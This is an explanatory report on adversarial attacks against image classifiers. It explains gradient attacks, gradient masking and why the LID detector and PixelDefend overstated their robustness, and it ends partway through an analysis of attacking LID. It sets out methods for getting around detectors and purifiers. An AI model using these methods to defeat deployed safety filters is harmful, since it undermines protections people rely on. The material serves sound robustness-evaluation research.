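# Why adversarial defences that hide vulnerabilities fail against adaptive attacks

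## Background: adversarial examples and the difference between hiding and removing them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, has 10 labels. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1,000 labels and about 1.28 million training pictures (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical weights come from training on labelled pictures. The chain ends in one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the largest number.

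An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such inputs for image-classifying networks in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, could make a network give ImageNet pictures any label they chose by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, which no viewer would notice.

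Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why small changes to the inputs can have such a large effect. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n is 3,072. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.031, the score moves by about 0.95, although no single input moves by more than 0.031. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

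### Budgets and threat models

An adversarial example changes an input only slightly, and the perturbation budget, ε, sets the largest change allowed under a stated measure of distance. The two measures most relevant here are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 lets every value move by about 8 of 256 brightness levels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested six of the nine defences it examined at that budget. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 0.031 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is smaller than that, but it lets the attacker change one value from 0 to 1 and leave the rest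 alone, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

The budget has to be small enough that no change within it alters the true label, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Otherwise a changed output might be correct. Such budgets are also rather artificial. A malware author wants the altered program to still do its damage, and may not care how many bytes differ. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but keep the budgets, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

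A budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the defence, while a black-box attacker can only send queries or develop attacks on another model. Without a threat model, nobody can test a claim of robustness, because no experiment would count as evidence against it.

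Carlini and colleagues base their default assumption about what the attacker knows on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot learn it from queries. A defence may therefore add fresh random noise on every query, as long as the attacker knows the noise's distribution, but it may not rely on adding one fixed secret vector to the output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtraction.

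### How gradient attacks search

The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the model's output on picture x fits the true label y. A white-box attacker searches for the picture within ε of x that makes the loss as large as possible. The attacker can't feasibly check every candidate, because a limit of 8 levels up or down gives 17 options for each of 3,072 values, and the number of combinations has more than 3,700 digits. The gradient, written ∇ₓL, makes the search practical by giving how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass.

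The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full budget, up where the slope of the loss is positive and down where it is negative. It is quick, but exact only if the loss is linear over that distance.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each:

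xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. FGSM is the one-step case. A typical current setting, from *MemLoss* (2025), is a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.01, 40 steps and 5 restarts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The final losses for each picture were close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks they studied, but it does not apply to models whose gradients are useless, and this limitation is the source of much of the trouble with later defences.

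Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack picks a target label t and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the squared ℓ2 distance. The second is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit, with a floor of −κ, where κ is the confidence parameter. With κ = 0, moving past the decision boundary, where the network's output changes, does not lower the second term any further. A larger κ produces a high-confidence adversarial example, one well beyond the boundary, but usually requires a larger change to the input. Carlini and Wagner made such examples on an undefended network and used them to fool a defended one. κ also matters for the detector in the next section.

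Carlini and Wagner chose logits after comparing seven ways of writing the second term, which differed in quality by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly recommended. Its slope was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original picture and about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search. A poor choice of loss can therefore make an attack do badly even on a model with no defence.

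### Three ways to respond

A defender can try to make the classifier correct on perturbed inputs. The main method is adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a two-level optimisation problem, in which the weights are chosen to minimise the average, over all pictures, of the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause.

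Some defences instead leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that tries to flag and reject adversarial inputs. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector does this using the distances between an input and its neighbours in the network's internal representations. An attacker then has to find one image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

Purification also leaves the classifier unchanged, but it alters the input before classification to try to remove the perturbation. PixelDefend, for example, replaces an image with a similar one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. An attacker then needs a perturbation that still causes an error after purification.

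Any of these defences could in principle shrink the set of inputs that cause an undetected error, but it could also leave the set unchanged and only make those inputs harder to find.

### One pixel

A picture with a single pixel of brightness x illustrates the difference. Suppose the classifier computes the score x − 0.5 and outputs "positive" when the score is at least zero. The input is x = 0.525, the true label is positive and the budget is ε = 0.031. The attacker wants to lower the score. The slope of the score is 1 everywhere, so lowering x lowers the score, and one FGSM step gives x′ = 0.525 − 0.031 = 0.494. The score is now −0.006, so the predicted label flips.

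Suppose the defender now rounds x down to the nearest 0.01 before classifying it. The original input becomes 0.52 and keeps its correct label, but the score now changes in steps as x increases. Raising x from 0.525 to 0.526 leaves the rounded value at 0.52, so the slope there is zero. The same is true everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where the slope is undefined. FGSM moves the input according to the sign of the slope, which is also zero, so it returns the input unchanged. Forty steps of PGD from the same starting point don't change it either. Measured accuracy under attack (the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a given attack) would be 100% for this input.

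But 0.494 rounds down to 0.49, which is still below 0.5, so the label still flips. Every brightness from 0.494 up to, but not including, 0.5 gives the wrong answer with or without rounding, so the two classifiers have exactly the same adversarial examples.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it. They can compute the slope on the classifier without the rounding and use that to attack the rounded one, or they can measure the rounded classifier's slope over a longer distance. The rounded score rises from 0 at x = 0.505 to 0.04 at x = 0.545, so the measured slope is 0.04/0.04 = 1, the same as before the rounding. Uesato and colleagues attacked real defences with a many-pixel version of this second method. Random guessing would also work here, since about one in ten of the allowed brightness values causes the error, but that is because this example has only one pixel.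 With 3,072 values, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

To remove the error, the defender would have to change the answer at 0.494, for instance by lowering the threshold to 0.49. But this would make a truly negative pixel at 0.465 vulnerable, because the attacker can raise it to 0.496, which was below the old threshold but is above the new one.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

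The rounding caused gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. An early real example was defensive distillation, a defence by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, often 100, and then drops the division after training. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits of such a network had grown roughly a hundredfold. Softmax then gave values so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In initial tests, the defence had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But the attack built on logits succeeded on every picture, with changes only slightly larger than those needed against an undefended network. Restoring the division by T was enough to make one of the older attacks work. The same change did not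 make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Athalye and colleagues gave the name obfuscated gradients to masking that follows from the design of the defence, whether or not the designer meant it. They described three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical instability.
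- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. The slope that the attacker computes belongs to one random draw, and the next draw has a different one.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a purifier that runs a network many times over. Slopes multiply along the chain, and a hundred factors of 0.5 leave about 10⁻³⁰.

The problem persists. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) presents a classifier with a hard step in its forward computation and acknowledges that this step obfuscates the gradients. It therefore reports the classifier's lowest accuracy across a suite of attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

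### What an attack can prove

An oblivious attack is designed against the model without its defence. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified, uses knowledge of how the defence works, and is limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues stress that running well-known attacks at their default settings is not an adaptive attack, because the attacks' inventors tuned them on older defences. The two attacks that got around the rounding defence were both adaptive, and each required only a line of arithmetic.

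Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working method to refute a claim of robustness, whereas the defender has to show that no method can work. The attack must stay within the defence's threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger ℓ2 distance does not refute the claim, even if its ℓ∞ distance is small, though it may still be worth knowing about.

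An attack can fail because the model has few adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, or because it has many and the attack missed them. Uesato and colleagues show why testing on more data does not help to tell these cases apart. Ordinary test accuracy can be too high or too low, but the error shrinks as the test set grows. Accuracy under attack can only overstate true robustness, because the worst input an attack finds is never worse than the worst input that exists, and testing on ten times as many images does not narrow that gap. Only a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the output on a given input, can rule out missed adversarial examples for that input, and such proofs are much harder to obtain than attacks.

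Failed attacks are some evidence that a defence works if the attackers understood it and badly wanted to break it. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to be that determined when attacking their own defences, right after spending months trying to make them work.

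## The defenders' own tests: how the LID detector and PixelDefend work and how they scored

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the LID detector, and *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the purifier of the same name. Both teams attacked their own defences before publishing and reported that the attacks failed. Both papers appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, where Ma and colleagues gave an oral presentation.

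### Estimating dimension from distances

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how many dimensions the data fill around a given point. In m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows in proportion to rᵐ, where r is the radius. If doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 4, then m is 2, and if it multiplies the volume by 8, then m is 3. LID applies the same reasoning to data, with the share of data points inside the ball standing in for its volume. Write F(r) for the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point x. The LID of x at distance r is

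LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

where F′ is the slope of F. The LID of x itself is the value that this approaches as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) = C·rᵐ for some constant C, then F′(r) = m·C·rᵐ⁻¹ and the formula gives exactly m. Real data rarely spread so evenly, so LID need not be a whole number.

Nobody knows F for photographs, so Ma and colleagues estimate LID from a sample. They take the distances r₁, r₂, … r_k from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, and compute

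LID(x) ≈ −( (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

If k = 4 and the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing each by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whose logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their mean is −0.592, so the LID estimate is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. If the distances are instead 3.0, 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0, the ratios are 0.75, 0.85, 0.925 and 1, the mean logarithm is −0.132, and the estimate is about 7.6.

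The fourth neighbour is equally far away in both cases. The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, and it is high when the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the k-th. This pattern indicates many dimensions because, in m dimensions, a ball of half the radius holds only 1/2ᵐ of the volume. That is a quarter in two dimensions but about a thousandth in ten, so in ten dimensions nearly all the neighbours sit close to the outer edge.

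LID can therefore separate points with the same measured density. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which a normal point and an adversarial point each had 50 neighbours at the same average distance. The estimated LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

### Why adversarial examples should score high

The argument for using LID relies on the common view that realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image allow, so they occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A normal image's neighbours mostly lie on the same surface, so its LID should be close to that surface's dimension.

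An attacker can change every pixel value, so the altered picture usually leaves the surface but stays near it. Ma and colleagues argue that the picture's neighbours then come from several surfaces. They reason that if nearly all the neighbours came from the original surface, the picture would probably not be adversarial. Points on several surfaces together span more dimensions than any one surface does, which should raise the estimate. In their conference talk, they called this "dimensional escape".

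The argument is plausible, but it should also apply to random noise, which likewise changes every pixel value and takes a picture off the surface. Yet at the network's last layer, noisy pictures had almost the same LID scores as normal ones. On CIFAR-10, the scores of adversarial pictures began to differ from the rest only in the fully connected layers near the end, and differed most clearly at the final softmax layer.

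The detector therefore mostly measures where the network's internal representation of a picture lands relative to those of normal pictures, which an attacker can partly control. In the second example above, moving the nearest neighbour from distance 3.0 to 1.0 lowers the estimate from 7.6 to about 2.5. With more neighbours, a single close one has less effect, but the attacker's task is still to move the representation near those of some normal pictures.

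### Training the detector

Ma and colleagues began with an ordinary trained classifier for each of three datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and SVHN, which contains house numbers cut from street photographs. They discarded the test pictures that the classifier got wrong, used 80% of the rest to train the detector and kept 20% to test it. They then split the pictures at random into minibatches of 100 and processed each minibatch as follows:

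1. Attack the 100 normal pictures to make 100 adversarial ones.
2. Add random noise to the same 100 pictures, matching the size of each adversarial change, to make 100 noisy ones.
3. Run all 300 through the classifier and record the activations, which are the numbers that each layer outputs.
4. At every layer, measure the ℓ2 distance from each of the 300 pictures to the normal pictures, and estimate its LID from the k nearest.

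The detector makes one LID estimate per layer for each picture. The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers, counting the input and the softmax, so each CIFAR-10 picture gets 26 estimates. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each estimate so that the weighted sum is high for adversarial pictures and low for the others. Noisy pictures count as non-adversarial, because a classifier should cope with harmless noise and the detector shouldn't flag it. To check a new picture, the detector estimates its LID at each layer from its distances to a minibatch of normal training pictures, then applies the same weights.

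Small minibatches reduce computation, but they make each image's neighbourhood less local. Ma and colleagues chose k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN, so the neighbourhood includes at least a fifth of the minibatch. They acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on samples this small, but argue that the logistic regression compensates. Minibatches of 1,000 gave even better detection.

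### Scores against known attacks

The paper measures detection by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detected attacks against false alarms as the detector's threshold varies. AUC is also the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial picture a higher score than a randomly chosen non-adversarial one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

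Ma and colleagues used five attacks. FGM is the one-step gradient attack that the previous section calls FGSM. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that step at a smaller size, much as PGD does. One version stops at the first misclassification and the other always takes 50 steps. JSMA changes the two most influential pixels at a time until the label flips. The optimisation attack is the one by Carlini and Wagner. The detector's AUC in per cent, when trained and tested on the same attack, was:

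| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 96.89 | 82.38 | 97.61 |
| BIM, stopping at the first error | 99.60 | 82.51 | 87.55 |
| BIM, 50 steps | 99.83 | 99.78 | 99.72 |
| JSMA | 92.24 | 95.87 | 95.07 |
| Optimisation attack | 99.24 | 98.94 | 97.60 |

All 15 figures are higher than those of the two earlier detectors in the comparison, used separately or combined. One of those detectors is based on kernel density and the other on the network's uncertainty. The scores against the optimisation attack stand out because Ma and colleagues considered it the most effective attack known. The weakest results are on CIFAR-10, where an AUC of about 82% means the detector puts more than one pair in six in the wrong order.

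A detector trained on one attack might learn only features specific to that attack. To check this, Ma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector on FGM alone and tested it on the other attacks. The AUC was 82.30% and 91.61% on the two versions of BIM, 89.93% on JSMA and 93.32% on the optimisation attack. They concluded that examples made by different attacks have similar dimensional properties. The result makes it less likely that the detector depends on quirks of FGM. But all five attacks were oblivious and none was designed to avoid a high LID, so the test can't show whether adversarial examples must have a high LID or only have one when nobody tries to lower it.

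One comparison result shows how much a detector's score can depend on the attacker's settings. The uncertainty detector, also trained on FGM, had an AUC of 91.27% on the optimisation attack but 2.65% on the 50-step version of BIM. An AUC of 2.65% means that the detector almost always rated an adversarial picture as more normal than a normal one. Ma and colleagues suggest that 50 steps pushed the pictures so far beyond the decision boundary that the network was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

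The LID detector held up in that test, which is evidence in its favour, but no other test used an attack that continued after it had succeeded. The optimisation attack changed CIFAR-10 pictures by an average ℓ2 distance of only 0.37, compared with 2.74 for FGM, so most of its examples probably lay just past the decision boundary. Ma and colleagues did not vary the attack's confidence parameter κ.

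### The attack on LID by its own designers

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with full access to the network and the detector. They modified the optimisation attack to look for a picture that is close to the original, gets the wrong label and has a low LID:

minimise ‖x − x′‖₂² + α · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ(LID(x′)) )

The first ℓ is a loss that falls as the network's output moves towards the wrong label, and the second falls as the LID score falls. The constant α sets the weight of both losses relative to the size of the change. For each picture, the attack searched for the best α between 0.001 and 1,000,000. It computed LID only at the layer just before the softmax.

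Ma and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 normal pictures per dataset against two versions of the detector. The attack failed every time on all three datasets against the full detector, which uses LID at every layer. It failed on 100% of MNIST pictures, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 97.2% of SVHN pictures against a simpler detector that uses LID only at the layer before the softmax. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection any harder.

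The result for the full detector is weaker than it looks. On CIFAR-10 the detector used 26 LID scores and the attack tried to lower only one, so even a successful search could have left the other 25 high enough for the detector to flag the input. The test of the simpler detector is fairer because the attack and detector use the same layer. But a single constant multiplies both losses, which fixes the balance between changing the label and lowering the LID. A determined attacker would have tuned the two separately and tried other loss functions when the first one failed.

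How much this matters depends on what Ma and colleagues were claiming. Athalye and colleagues, who had corresponded with them, report that Ma's group did not intend LID as a defence. A slide from the talk quotes Ma and colleagues describing their aim as "characterizing adversarial subspaces instead of proposing a perfect detection method". But their paper also lists the detector's robustness to the optimisation attack as a contribution, and uses the adaptive test to support this. A reader could reasonably have taken that as a claim about security.

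By the time of the talk, critics had fooled the detector with high-confidence examples, and Ma and colleagues replied on the same slide. They had repeated the CIFAR-10 test on networks trained with batch normalisation, which keeps the activations in each layer on a steady scale. The AUC was 98.75% against the optimisation attack at κ = 0 and 98.45% at κ = 40, so the detector could recognise high-confidence examples on those networks. This answers the narrower criticism that detection works only near the boundary, but it doesn't show how well the detector would handle an attack designed to beat it and batch normalisation together.

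### PixelCNN and the probability of an image

Song and colleagues based PixelDefend on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie mainly in regions where the distribution of training images has low probability, and that classifiers fail there because they weren't trained on such images. They compare this to training a classifier on MNIST and testing it on street numbers.

To test the hypothesis they needed a model that assigns a probability to any image, and they used PixelCNN, a neural network that does so one value at a time. It goes through the image row by row and, for each colour value, outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible levels given all the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product:

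p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

For a CIFAR-10 image this product has 3,072 factors and is extremely small, so Song and colleagues convert it to bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(X) divided by 3,072. Lower values mean more probable images. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels at every step would score 8 bits per dimension, while CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0 under PixelCNN. An increase of only 0.1 bits per dimension multiplies p(X) by 2⁻³⁰⁷, or roughly 10⁻⁹².

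Detection works by ranking. Suppose there are N training images and T of them are no more probable than the new image. The p-value of the new image is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If only 499 of them are at least as improbable as the new one, p is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. An image drawn from the same distribution as the training set is equally likely to have any rank, so it would get a p-value this low only about 1% of the time. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, which suggests that PixelCNN had not just memorised its training set.

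Song and colleagues then changed test images by up to 8 levels using random noise, FGSM, BIM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and moves the image toward the nearest point on it. PixelCNN gave the altered images noticeably lower probabilities, although it used no information about the attacks or the classifier. The test worked best on noise, FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes, but the p-values for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images were also clearly uneven. Uesato and colleagues confirmed the effect with their own PixelCNN. When the attacker ignored the detector, a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension caught 99.7% of PGD examples at 8 levels and flagged 1% of clean images.

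The noise result is some evidence against the hypothesis. Of 10,000 test images, 175 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension when clean, and 9,874 did after random noise was added. The classifier, a 62-layer ResNet, still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. If low probability were enough to cause errors, noise should have done about as much damage as an attack.

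Song and colleagues respond that tolerance of noise comes from the network's design, not from the data. As an example, they describe a hypothetical classifier that behaves like the ResNet below 4.5 bits per dimension and gives random labels above it. It would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. The example shows that good performance on clean data guarantees nothing in improbable regions. Purification, however, relies on classifiers being trustworthy in probable regions. The evidence for that is weaker, because the ResNet got 8% of clean test images wrong, and those are ordinary members of the distribution. Song and colleagues also observe that PixelCNN is much better at revealing changes that lower an image's probability than changes that raise it.

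### Purifying an image one value at a time

Detection can only reject an image, and many applications need a label. PixelDefend therefore looks for the most probable image within a set distance of the input and gives that to the classifier:

maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

Finding the true maximum would take far too long, so PixelDefend uses a greedy procedure that chooses each value in turn and never revises it. For example, if the next value in the input is 120 and ε_defend is 16, the setting for CIFAR-10, the allowed range is 104 to 136. PixelCNN computes probabilities for all 256 levels, given the values already purified. PixelDefend then picks the most probable of the 33 allowed levels, even if a level outside the range is more probable. With some caching, it processes about 3.6 CIFAR-10 images a second on one graphics processor.

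PixelDefend deliberately lets the purifier change each value by more than the attacker can. If the attacker can move each value by 8 levels and the purifier by 16, the original image is always among the candidates. But the purifier selects probable values, which may not be the original ones, and a value can end up as many as 24 levels from the original. Song and colleagues found that purified images were more probable than the attacked ones but still less probable than clean ones.

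Purification also alters images that nobody has attacked, and too large a budget would turn every image into the same highly probable one. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ResNet's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. An adaptive version limits this damage by leaving an image alone if it scores below 3.2 bits per dimension, which is slightly above the average for test images. Song and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data as the lowest value that didn't weaken the defence against their strongest attack. They acknowledge that this makes the adaptive version depend on knowing the attacks in advance. The threshold also lets an adversarial image reach the classifier unpurified if the image is probable enough to score below it.

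### Scores on CIFAR-10

At 8 of 255 levels, Song and colleagues reported these accuracies in per cent for the ResNet. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks:

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 91 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with BIM | 87 | 52 | 32 | 48 | 42 | 32 |
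| PixelDefend | 85 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 | 46 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM and adaptive PixelDefend | 90 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 80 | 70 |

PixelDefend raised the lowest accuracy of a normally trained ResNet from 0% to 46% without retraining. With a VGG network, the figure was 61%. The headline figure of 70% comes from combining adaptive PixelDefend with a classifier adversarially trained with FGSM. Song and colleagues suggest that the two work well together because the adversarially trained network tolerates the part of the perturbation that purification leaves behind. The best earlier defence in their comparison, adversarial training with BIM, scored 32%. The advantage was larger at 16 levels (56% against 6%) and smaller at 2 levels (81% against 74%).

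The 32% was a fairly low baseline. During adversarial training, Song and colleagues drew each example's budget at random between 0 and 16 levels, with about seven in ten below 8. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at the same budget, and their network kept 47% accuracy at about 8 levels when Athalye and colleagues attacked it, one point above PixelDefend on a normally trained ResNet. The combined system's 70% would still be a large improvement, if accurate.

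Song and colleagues considered only white-box attacks, by which they meant that the attacker could use the classifier's weights. But the attacks behind the table ignored the purifier, so in this report's terms they were white-box towards the classifier and oblivious towards the defence. Uesato and colleagues describe them as transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes an image that fools the undefended network and hopes it also fools the defended one. Uesato and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a version of PixelDefend and got 75% at 8 levels, so the high scores did not depend on one implementation.

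### Three reasons to expect an attack to fail

A proper test would be an end-to-end attack, which targets the purifier and the classifier together. Song and colleagues tried one and gave three reasons for believing adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find.

The defenders built a differentiable version of PixelDefend by unrolling it, which means writing out the whole purification as one very long network, and then ran BIM on it. The gradients vanished on the way back through the network, and BIM returned images identical to the originals. Making 100 such images took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, and none of them fooled PixelDefend.

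Like PGD on the rounded pixel in the previous section, BIM had not tested any perturbation. The 10 hours come to 6 minutes per image, which is inconvenient for a researcher testing 10,000 images but little obstacle to someone who needs to get one image past a filter. Athalye and colleagues argue that an evaluation should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because a defence that only slows attacks does not make the classifier more robust.

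The second reason was that Song and colleagues found PixelCNN's probability hard to optimise with gradients. Before turning to the greedy procedure, they had tried to purify images with L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimiser. They ran it on 10 attacked images from 100 random starting points each, and most runs ended with an image less probable than the one they were trying to improve. They concluded that the probability has a rugged landscape where gradients help little, and that this makes gradient-based attacks especially difficult.

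That conclusion depended on a detail of the model. The PixelCNN in PixelDefend treats the 256 levels as separate categories, so no formula ties the probability of level 121 to that of level 120. Uesato and colleagues used a variant that describes the probabilities with a few smooth curves, and with it gradient descent could easily raise an image's probability. An attacker also only needs an image that the classifier gets wrong after purification, not the most probable image, so one optimiser's failure to solve the purifier's problem is only indirect evidence about whether an attack can succeed.

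The last reason was that PixelCNN and the classifier are separately trained models. The changes that make an image more probable under PixelCNN should therefore have little to do with those that make the classifier fail, so Song and colleagues inferred that fooling both at once is harder.

Satisfying both conditions at once is harder than satisfying one, but not by much. When the two directions are merely unrelated, progress on one condition does not undo progress on the other. Suppose the slopes of the two quantities are like independent draws from the same bell curve. An attacker who moves each pixel value according to the sign of the sum of its two slopes then gets about 71% (1/√2) of the change in each quantity that the same budget would achieve for that quantity alone. This estimate assumes that both quantities are roughly linear within the budget, which may not hold for PixelCNN. Strong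 opposition between the two directions would have been a much better argument than low correlation, but Song and colleagues did not claim to have found it.

They did present all this as evidence and not as proof, and they promised to release their code and invited others to attack it.

### Signs of weak attacks in the original results

Tests against a fixed list of attacks can show that a defence resists those attacks, which is useful to know when attackers are unaware of the defence. The published figures for the LID detector and PixelDefend already gave reasons to doubt that either could resist attacks beyond those tested.

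In the PixelDefend table, the defence reverses the attacks' order of strength. Against the undefended ResNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0% and FGSM reduced it to 15%. With PixelDefend in place, FGSM reduced accuracy to 46% and the Carlini–Wagner attack only to 78%. BIM did no better than FGSM, although its many small steps should beat FGSM's single step when an attack is aimed at the system under test. These attacks were aimed at the classifier alone, and the finely tuned changes that worked best against the undefended classifier were the easiest for PixelDefend to undo.

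A larger budget should also help the attacker, but for the ResNet with PixelDefend, accuracy stayed at 78% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 80% under DeepFool at budgets of 2, 8 and 16 levels. Both attacks look for the smallest change that fools the undefended network and stop when they find it, so they left most of the larger budgets unused. The 78% at 16 levels therefore measures accuracy under much smaller changes.

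The LID test set no limit on how much the attack could change a picture. Its objective favours small changes, but with α as high as 1,000,000 the size of the change hardly counts. This guarantees that solutions exist. For example, the attack could turn a photograph of a cat into an ordinary photograph of a dog. The network would label it a dog, and the detector would let it through, as a useful detector must for most ordinary photographs. The result would not be considered an adversarial example, but it would satisfy the objective. The attack nevertheless failed on at least 95.7% of pictures in every setting and on all 1,000 MNIST digits. Athalye and colleagues take such a failure to mean that the search has become stuck, and they note that a slight change to the loss function often restores the success rate to 100%.

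## Attack experiments aimed at LID and PixelDefend

When Ma and colleagues attacked their own detector, the attack failed on at least 95.7% of images, even though it could change them by any amount. Athalye and colleagues traced this failure to the step that picks an input's nearest neighbours.

### Why gradient descent could not lower the LID score

The attack tried to lower LID by following its slope. For a given set of neighbours, the LID estimate is a smooth function of the distances r₁ to r_k, and differentiating it gives

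∂LID/∂rᵢ = LID² / (k · rᵢ) for i < k

∂LID/∂r_k = −LID² · (k − 1) / (k · r_k)

The signs mean the estimate falls when the picture moves closer to one of its first k − 1 neighbours, or further from the k-th. A picture with a high LID has neighbours at nearly equal distances, so with k = 20, the 20th neighbour has about 19 times as much influence on the slope as any other. Gradient descent therefore mostly moves the picture away from the 20th neighbour.

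That soon stops helping. In the earlier example, the neighbours were at distances 3.0, 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0, and the LID was about 7.6. Suppose there is also a fifth normal picture at 4.1. If the attacker could push the fourth neighbour out to 4.5 without moving the others, the formula would give an LID of about 4.5 for those four pictures. But once the fourth neighbour is further away than 4.1, the fifth picture replaces it, and the estimate stops falling at about 6.6. A high LID means that many pictures lie at nearly the same distance, so a tiny move can change which ones count as neighbours.

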